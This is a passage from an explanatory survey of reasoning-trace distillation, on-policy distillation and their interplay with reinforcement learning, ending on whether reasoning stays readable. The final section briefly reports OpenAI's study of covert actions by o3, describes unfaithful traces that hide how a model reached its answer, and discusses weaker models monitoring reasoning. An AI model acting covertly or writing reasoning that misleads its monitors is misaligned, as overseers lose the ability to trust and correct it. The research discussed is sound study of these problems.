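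To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. The small student's score rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student rose from 30% to 37%, better than the 34% it reached with the larger model's own correct solutions. But the paraphrases were barely closer to the student, whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. Something else about the paraphrases, perhaps a more regular layout, may explain part of the gain. The scores are also each run's best test result during training, which favors noisier runs.

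Correctness matters a good deal when style is held fixed. In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues mixed the same model's correct solutions with deliberately flawed ones it had written, which contained made-up formulas and false lemmas.

| Share of flawed solutions | Student's score on MATH-500 | Loss before training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
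| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

The student found all five mixtures about equally familiar, yet its score fell by almost two thirds. Correct traces also worked better on the number game Countdown, where a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The same student scored 36% with correct traces and 16% with wrong ones. Ordinary wrong-answer traces do so little harm on other tasks probably because most of their steps are sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four of ten traces with correct answers, so checking the final answer is only a rough test of the steps before it.

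### Changes inside the model

Other researchers have examined the student's internals for signs of what training changed. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that goes with a behaviour, then add that direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with the student that DeepSeek made from it. The student wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. Both models then read the same traces. For each model, the researchers computed

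$$v = \text{mean activation just before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

The best results came from the tenth of the models' 32 layers, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. Adding the base model's direction to the student's activations made the student backtrack far more often, and the student's own direction had about the same effect. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean identical). But neither direction made the base model backtrack.

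So the base model already had the signal, and fine-tuning taught the student to backtrack in response to it. It is less clear what the signal represents. The base model produced it while reading someone else's reasoning, so it could represent something any good reader would notice, such as doubt about the last step. Other factors also seem to affect backtracking, since Ward and colleagues found the signal in many places where no backtracking followed and saw backtracking where the signal was absent. Random noise also somewhat increased the number of "Wait"s. They studied one pair of models and present the result as an existence proof.

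A larger study reached a different conclusion about distillation, despite a title that seems to agree. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild nine reasoning models from their base models plus a small set of added parts:

1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The sorting used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations in terms of a few recurring patterns.
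2. For each category, they trained a steering direction that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. They let the base model write while the reasoning model read along. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the program added that category's direction to the base model.

If this hybrid solves problems nearly as well as the reasoning model, then the base model could already carry out the steps and lacked only a sense of when to use them. The measure is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

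$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Three of the nine reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B. Their scores on MATH-500 were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | SFT on traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
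| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three math tests, the hybrids recovered 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. For distilled models, the paper reports an average of 11%, including QwQ-32B. DeepSeek's four students alone average about 8%, and for the two smallest the hybrid did no better than the base model. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two reinforcement-learning models tested this way, so the method depends on picking the right kind of step.

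Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. The claim that base models already know how to reason therefore applies to models trained with reinforcement learning. The inference about distillation is weaker because it rests on low recovery. This could mean that the base model lacks R1's ways of reasoning, or only that a dozen steering directions are too crude to bring them out, and Venhoff and colleagues accept that either is possible. The inference doesn't contradict the backtracking result, because DeepSeek's Llama student, which appears in both studies, could have learned a new response to a signal the base model already had.

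In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. They ranked the sentences in each trace by how much attention each received from later sentences, once using the teacher's attention and once using the student's. On math traces, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 before training and 0.78 after. Training brought the student closer to its teacher, but most of the agreement was already there.

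Behavioural evidence is also mixed. In an experiment reported in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned individual algebra problems through SFT but made no progress when it then practised chains of them with reinforcement learning. When the SFT data included some two-part chains, the same reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts. In this experiment, the model needed SFT to learn to combine problems before reinforcement learning could extend that skill, although the paper notes a conflicting study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills. Yu and colleagues cite further evidence that models trained only on the shortest correct path never learn to backtrack.

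Li, Cao and colleagues, however, found that on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, one answer from a trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before SFT. Models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from SFT, as we would expect if SFT mostly makes existing ability more reliable. SFT probably does this and also teaches new habits of working, though the usefulness of those habits is limited by the knowledge they draw on.

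### The same problems, two teachers

If students take over a teacher's habits, some teachers should suit them better than others of equal strength. Li, Xi and colleagues (April 2026) tested this with unusually good controls in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered the same 500,000 or so hard math problems. A program confirmed that every trace reached the right answer. Four students then trained on each set with identical settings and about the same number of updates. The reported scores are averages over five math tests.

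| Student | Average, R1 traces | Average, gpt-oss traces | AIME 2024, R1 | AIME 2024, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 52.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% | 20.1% | 53.8% |

Every student scored higher when trained on gpt-oss traces than on R1 traces, by about 5 points for the Qwen models and 21 for Llama. Tripling the number of updates didn't remove the difference. Neither did raising the limit on answer length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, which should have helped the R1 students because R1's traces are longer. The Llama result calls for some caution, because DeepSeek's own Llama student of the same size scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, so training on R1's style of reasoning doesn't necessarily leave Llama at 20%. The traces from the later version of R1, or this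 training recipe, may have suited Llama badly.

The students fitted R1's traces better than gpt-oss's, although R1's were the worse training data. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. This counts somewhat against the idea that students learn most from text close to their own. Loss seems to be lower on R1's traces because much of their text is routine. After training, Qwen3-8B had a loss under 0.1 on about three quarters of R1's tokens. The losses were much closer on words where the reasoning turns, such as "Perhaps" in R1's traces or "Thus" in gpt-oss's (1.5 and 1.8). A low average loss may just mean that more of a trace is routine text.

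Li, Xi and colleagues then had a language model label each step in the traces. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss's. R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, so it often dropped an idea before working it out. The students copied this. Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces jumped between proposals more often than the same model trained on gpt-oss's, and sometimes returned to dead ends it had already tried.

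Two further experiments suggest that the branching itself does harm. Deleting a random 10% of the steps hurt students of gpt-oss clearly but hardly affected students of R1, and sometimes even helped them, as one would expect if many of R1's steps lead nowhere. (Hwang and colleagues' gain from cutting the middle of traces may have the same cause.) The other experiment sorted R1's traces by how many of their steps contained words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". With the number of updates held constant, Qwen3-8B averaged:

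| R1 traces used for training | Average |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4% |
| The half with the least branching | 59.6% |
| The half with the most branching | 56.2% |
| All except the longest 20% | 54.5% |

Dropping the longest traces made the results worse, so length is not the problem. But branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers. Keeping the better half of R1's traces recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points that separated the two students, and the cause of the rest is unknown. Also, all five tests were in mathematics.

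Students may need to see mistakes found and corrected, but gain nothing from a string of ideas that the teacher never follows up. That would reconcile this result with the earlier experiments, in which deleting a trace's exploratory steps severely hurt the student's performance. A teacher's benchmark score doesn't show which kind of exploration its traces contain. R1 and gpt-oss-120b perform about equally well, and QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 even though R1 is generally stronger.

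### Small students and long traces

The smallest students have the most trouble learning from long traces. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which weak models failed to learn the more complex patterns in these traces. They also cite two kinds of remedy. One is to make the examples easier by mixing in short traces or using traces from a smaller teacher. The other is to train a medium-sized model on the large teacher's traces and then have it write the examples for the small student.

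A student's size alone doesn't determine how much it gains from reasoning traces. Ren and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing from 20,480 traces, yet DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 28.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's student had 800,000 examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics, and either could account for the difference.

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the French company Mistral on models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, describes how ordinary SFT on reasoning traces left the 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy. Its output was very repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. To fix this, Mistral trained it to match the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, and not just the text. The model became less verbose, and the reinforcement learning that followed became more stable.

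The report gives no scores for this change, but it would plausibly work because the teacher's probabilities contain information that its text leaves out. If the teacher was about equally likely to write "Wait" or finish, and wrote "Wait", only the probabilities show the student that finishing was just as reasonable. Mistral also found the 3-billion-parameter model more sensitive to training settings than the larger models in its family, so better-tuned SFT might have avoided some of the trouble.

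During pretraining, Mistral's students learned more from the weaker Mistral Small 3.1 than from Mistral Medium 3, but during later training the stronger teacher was better. Adding long traces to the data for Mistral's chat models raised their scores in mathematics and science, but also made them reflect and backtrack more than Mistral wanted from a general-purpose chat model.

### On-policy distillation

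Choosing better traces, or matching probabilities on them, still trains the student on text that it didn't write. On-policy distillation removes that mismatch. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes it, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes its own attempt.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the student's token.
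3. Each token gets a score, positive if the teacher finds it likelier than the student did and negative if less likely.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The student then writes new attempts.

The score for the token at position t is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}$$

where T is the teacher, S the student and y the student's attempt. Both probabilities take into account the problem, x, and the attempt so far. Suppose that a student working on the pencil problem has just written "so 5 packs." It might declare this the answer with probability 0.6, where the teacher would do so with probability 0.05. If it does, the token gets log(0.05/0.6) = −2.5. If the student writes "Wait" instead, to which it gave 0.1 and the teacher 0.6, the token gets log(0.6/0.1) = +1.8. The teacher never has to solve the problem itself,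 and unlike a check of the final answer, its scores show where an attempt went wrong.

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the size of a token's update is proportional to the gap between the two log-probabilities times 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for the token. For the same gap, a less likely token therefore gets a larger update. In the example, this gives 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 for the early answer and 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.6 for "Wait". In the paper's experiments with Qwen3 models on mathematics, tokens to which the student had given low probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the total update.

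Over many attempts, these updates minimise the gap between the two models on text that the student writes. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) states the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas SFT on the teacher's text minimises the forward version, KL(teacher ‖ student). The order matters when the student is too small to copy everything. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the forward version penalises a student for missing anything the teacher might write, so a small student spreads its probability too widely. The reverse version penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, and lets it ignore the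 teacher's other options.

In a hypothetical example, a teacher solves a problem by algebra or geometry equally often and almost never tries a third approach, which doesn't work. One student has learned only algebra. Another has learned both good methods but tries the third approach 30% of the time.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Dead end | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
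| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student that specialises | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that spreads out | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The second student scores much better on SFT's measure. The first student, the specialist, scores better on the reverse measure and solves the problem, but its answers are less varied because it has nearly lost a method that worked.

The reverse version is also poor at teaching anything that the student never does. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives how strongly each version pushes on a token's raw score v:

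$$\text{forward: } \pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

Training moves the score in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign. If the teacher would write "Wait" with probability 0.6 and the student with probability 0.001, the forward push is about 0.6. In the reverse version, the student's probability of 0.001 multiplies the whole expression, so the push is close to zero. A student that never checks its work will seldom learn to do so from its own attempts, which is a good reason to begin with SFT on traces, as Motif 3's developers did.

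The amount of computation depends partly on how much of the vocabulary the comparison covers. DeepSeek-V4 uses the full vocabulary, while Motif 3 uses only the single token described in the steps above. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* describes a compromise that compares only the tokens the student ranks highest.

The rest of the cost comes from running the teacher throughout training. By the same rule of thumb as for OpenThinker3-7B, with reading a token counted like writing one, a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student need roughly these operations per training token:

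| | Writing the text | Teacher's scoring | Training the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 14 billion (student) | 64 billion | 42 billion | 120 billion |
| SFT, one pass | 64 billion (teacher) | none | 42 billion | 106 billion |
| SFT, average over five passes | 13 billion (teacher) | none | 42 billion | 55 billion |

SFT and on-policy distillation use about the same amount of computation if SFT uses each trace once. But a developer can reuse stored traces for several passes and for other students, whereas on-policy distillation needs new attempts and scores throughout training. In this example, on-policy distillation uses a little over twice as much computation per token as five-pass SFT, so it saves computation only if the student needs less than half as many tokens. The teacher can, however, score an attempt faster than it could write one, because it processes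 the whole attempt at once.

Developers of large models have mostly used the method late in training, to merge specialist models or recover skills lost in earlier stages, as with DeepSeek-V4, Beam and GLM-5. A newer use is training agents. At each turn, the student writes its reasoning and then a command, and the teacher normally reads and scores both. *Muted Distillation* proposes hiding the reasoning from the teacher, to train agents that use fewer tokens for reasoning.

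## Distillation compared and combined with reinforcement learning

SFT on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can train the same model on the same problems, but they give it very different information. A 5,000-token trace supplies 5,000 targets, all from someone else's solution. A 5,000-token attempt in RLVR earns one score, and training pushes every token in it in the same direction, whether that token carried the key idea or a slip that happened not to matter. (On-policy distillation combines the student's own text with a score for each token.)

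The single score applies to text that the model wrote itself, so training corrects mistakes the model really makes. The drawback is that the model has to succeed sometimes, because RLVR learns only from groups that mix correct and wrong attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and under 0.1% for one it solves once in ten thousand.

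### The comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model

DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning on math, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, and another by SFT on its 800,000 examples.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
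| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation works better than reinforcement learning for small models and takes less computation, though advancing beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. For a developer who already has a strong teacher, the table is good evidence for distillation. It doesn't show that distillation needs less computation overall, because the teacher got its ability from reinforcement learning on a model about twenty times larger. The comparison also doesn't test the two methods together, because DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning, although it expected that to help them substantially.

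Reinforcement learning can take this base model above 47.0%. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested three public models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone. They compared these with a student they trained on just 920 traces from R1, one for every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. They kept the traces with wrong answers, about 15% of the total.

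| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 0 | 16.8% | 46.9% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3% | 48.7% | 10.2% | 48.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9% | 65.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6% | 71.3% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| Student of R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

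DAPO-32B scored slightly higher on AIME than DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning run, but the distilled student scored well above both. Training on past AIME problems probably helped the student, though some of the reinforcement-learning models had also trained on some of them. On GPQA, the student led the best of these models by only 2.3 points.

Hu and colleagues also found that the base model and DAPO-32B almost never wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", while the student wrote them constantly. Blocking those words lowered the student's AIME 2024 score to 50.3%, about level with DAPO-32B, and the student sometimes wrote equivalent phrases in Chinese instead. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes now and then, so it has little to strengthen if the base model hardly ever reconsiders an approach.

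Reinforcement learning can also teach a model bad habits. DAPO-32B's training problems all had whole-number answers. On a MATH-500 problem whose answer was a fraction, the model worked out a fraction and then gave a whole number. It scored 68.0% on MATH-500 overall, below the base model's 70.1%.

### Whether SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

The best-known argument for reinforcement learning concerns transfer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it with a rule changed in each. In the first task, the model combines four playing cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows directions through a city. It trained with moves such as "north" and "east" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.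 After some initial SFT, training continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for each.

| Success under the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text (per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
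| Navigation, shown as images (per step) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

More supervised fine-tuning lowered every score. One fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, as we would expect if the model kept giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning produced small gains of 3 to 11 points.

The training data may explain much of this. Every example used the same rule, so a student could predict the solutions perfectly without reading the rule in the prompt. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to generalize to fixed instructions like these. Varying the instructions during training let models follow new ones, and adding reasoning traces helped them with harder versions of a task, such as larger boards in the puzzle game Sokoban. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. Ren and colleagues found that scores outside mathematics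 dip and then recover during training, so generalization also depends on training for long enough.

The most recent reply concerns the amount of data. Reinforcement learning typically draws many attempts at each question, while an SFT dataset often contains one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of SFT data to match. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and averaged its scores on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question raised that average from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT on about 15,000 correct solutions, one per question, did worse. SFT came close with 39,000 correct solutions, the number produced during the reinforcement-learning run. It matched reinforcement learning when 98,000 wrong solutions were added to equal the total number of attempts.

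SFT came out ahead when 90% of the solutions came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best SFT result therefore depended on earlier reinforcement learning.

These tests partly measure whether a model answers in a form that the scoring program accepts. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%, and a student trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question 1.1%. The gap between the two trained models on this test alone adds 3.7 points to the difference between their averages over twelve tests.

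Chu and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold for SFT on narrow, uniform examples, but it is a poor guide to the effects of training on large, varied sets of long traces.

### The pass@k argument

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue nearly the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while distillation lets it solve new ones. Their evidence is pass@k at large values of k.

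Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always uses the approach that works for A.

| Attempts (k) | Before: A | Before: B | Before: average | After: A | After: B | After: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
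| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the untrained one solves more problems when given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, code and problems with images, across several model families. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, however, stayed well above its base model at every k.

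When k is large, a model can get a problem right by luck. A program guessing at random among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would get a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct attempts at the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Coding problems are harder to solve by luck, since a program has to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed on those problems too.

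The claim about distillation rests on less evidence because it comes from one student model, but Hu and colleagues' table is consistent with it. On AIME 2024, SimpleRL-32B gained 10.5 points over the base model at pass@1 and only 1.8 at pass@8, whereas the student distilled from R1 gained 44 points at pass@1 and 36 at pass@8. According to *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026), *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani and colleagues, 2026) also found that SFT increases the number of correct solution paths.

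Some evidence, however, suggests that reinforcement learning can take a model past its base model's limits. DAPO-32B beat the base model by 24 points at pass@8, although eight attempts are too few to show whether that lead would last with more attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Because the new approaches come from a teacher, this is better evidence for combining distillation with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would exceed the base model's limits.

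Even if they are right, the practical loss may be small. Few users will try a problem 256 times, and without a way to check answers, they couldn't pick out the correct one.

### SFT first, then reinforcement learning

If distillation brings in new approaches and reinforcement learning makes them reliable, it makes sense to distill first. During SFT, the model imitates traces until it solves a fair share of the problems, so RLVR then has both successes and failures to learn from. SFT also teaches the model to answer in a form that a program can score. When Chu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their Llama model without SFT, every run failed because the model's answers were long and rambling.

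Many researchers have tried to improve on SFT followed by reinforcement learning by combining the two in a single stage, for example by adding a teacher's solution to each group of the model's own attempts. They reported that several of these methods scored higher. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two software bugs had weakened the SFT runs in many of these comparisons.

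The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A full batch rarely fits in GPU memory, so the software processes it in pieces and adds up the adjustments from each piece before updating the model. When developers moved the update step off the GPU to save memory, the update used only the first piece's adjustments. With eight pieces per batch, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the model.

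The second bug was that some programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gives too much weight to pieces with few tokens. If one piece has 1,000 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another has 9,000 with an average of 0.5, the correct average is 0.55, but the faulty method gives 0.75.

Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0% on six tests, and the DeepSpeed fix alone accounted for most of that. A separate program without either bug gave 53.8%. The mixed methods themselves ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug hurt only the side they were trying to beat. Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected pipeline with five mixed methods:

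| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six math tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% | 62.5% | 21.5% |

The difference was largest for Llama, which starts out weaker at mathematics. After SFT, it solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning, while the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran started near zero and never passed 30%. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, and a higher learning rate, the Qwen model still scored 55.6% on the math tests.

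Reinforcement learning also repaired some of the side effects of SFT. It shortened the Qwen model's responses from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, and it raised the model's GPQA score from 24.6%, no better than guessing, to 40.6%, even though the reinforcement learning used only math problems.

One mixed method did better on the three tests outside mathematics. All the training was on math with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Limozin and colleagues didn't test a mixed method on a model that had already been through proper SFT. Their result removes the published evidence against the plain pipeline but doesn't rule out improving on it.

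### Choosing where to stop SFT

Developers usually pick the SFT model with the best test scores and train it further with reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters through both stages and found this way of choosing a model unreliable. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

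An invented example shows how a higher score can hide a worse starting point:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always solves half the problems, never the rest | Solves every problem 40% of the time |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 40% |
| Pass@64 | 50% | 100% |
| Groups of eight attempts that give a signal | 0% | 98% |

Checkpoint 1 looks better, but reinforcement learning can't improve it at all.

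Long SFT on the same examples pushes a model towards the first kind of checkpoint, because the model comes to put nearly all its probability on a single next token and its attempts become more alike. In Kang and colleagues' runs, eight passes over a dataset gave a higher score than two after SFT, but a clearly lower one after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. Training on the shortest examples had a similar effect. Scores rose quickly at first but ended lower than with randomly chosen examples.

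Two other measurements, pass@k at a large k and the loss on held-out traces, predicted the final score much better. Held-out loss rises when a model overfits. Kopiczko and colleagues' heavily repeated training more than doubled accuracy and also raised this loss, so it may suit a model that stops at SFT but be risky for one that goes on to reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helps, since Kang and colleagues usually got better final results from two passes over half the examples than from one pass over all of them.

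*POPE* (2026) describes the same problem on hard questions. An SFT warm start narrowed the model's choices, and with reinforcement learning the model then solved fewer of those questions than when it instead received the opening of a known solution as a hint. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) calls this a loss of plasticity and proposes resetting some of the neurons behind the overconfident predictions.

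Yu and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points, but one of them, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), recommends waiting until SFT is saturated, which it defines by the lowest loss on held-out examples. Both descriptions may fit the same checkpoint, since held-out loss can reach its minimum well before the test score peaks. Stopping SFT too soon is also harmful. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) tested starting reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 or 16 passes of SFT, and the runs that started after 1 and 16 passes collapsed.

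Models with similar benchmark scores and initial rewards can still perform differently after reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents whose SFT covered only their own actions with agents that also learned to predict the environment's responses. The 4-billion-parameter versions began reinforcement learning with similar rewards and output variety. By the end, the agent that had also learned to predict the environment's responses earned higher rewards with shorter trajectories.

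## Whether the reasoning stays readable

Legibility is how well a reader, human or model, can follow a reasoning trace. A legible trace can still be wrong, as in "69 / 12 = 5.75, so 5 packs" for the pencil problem from the first section. The trace "short 69, 12s, 5.75, 六 ok" reaches the right answer but is hard to follow (六 is Chinese for six). Legibility also differs from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A model that found "6 packs" in a note in its prompt could write out a clear, correct calculation that it never relied on.

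Users want legible traces so they can check answers, and overseers want them as evidence of what a model is doing. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI reports that extra training cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, but that these results rely on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning. Models write far more text than people can read, so other models, often smaller and cheaper, do much of this checking. It therefore matters whether weak models, as well as people, can follow a trace.

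### How DeepSeek repaired R1-Zero's traces

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers, and placed no other constraint on the reasoning. The resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the switching to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages. The reward for correct answers did not penalize switching.

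To prepare cold-start data for R1, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of several thousand prompts. It kept those with correct answers and used simple rules to remove repetitive or mixed-language text. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also prompted its chat model V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question and then write a clear solution, since R1-Zero had given only the final answer.

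The rewriting also changed the traces' voice, and it partly explains R1's chatty self-questioning. R1-Zero's traces tended to use "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1's more often use "I". DeepSeek chose this style mainly to please users, and it warns that the style may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek did not rely on SFT alone to keep the traces readable. During reinforcement learning it added a reward for keeping to one language:

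$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

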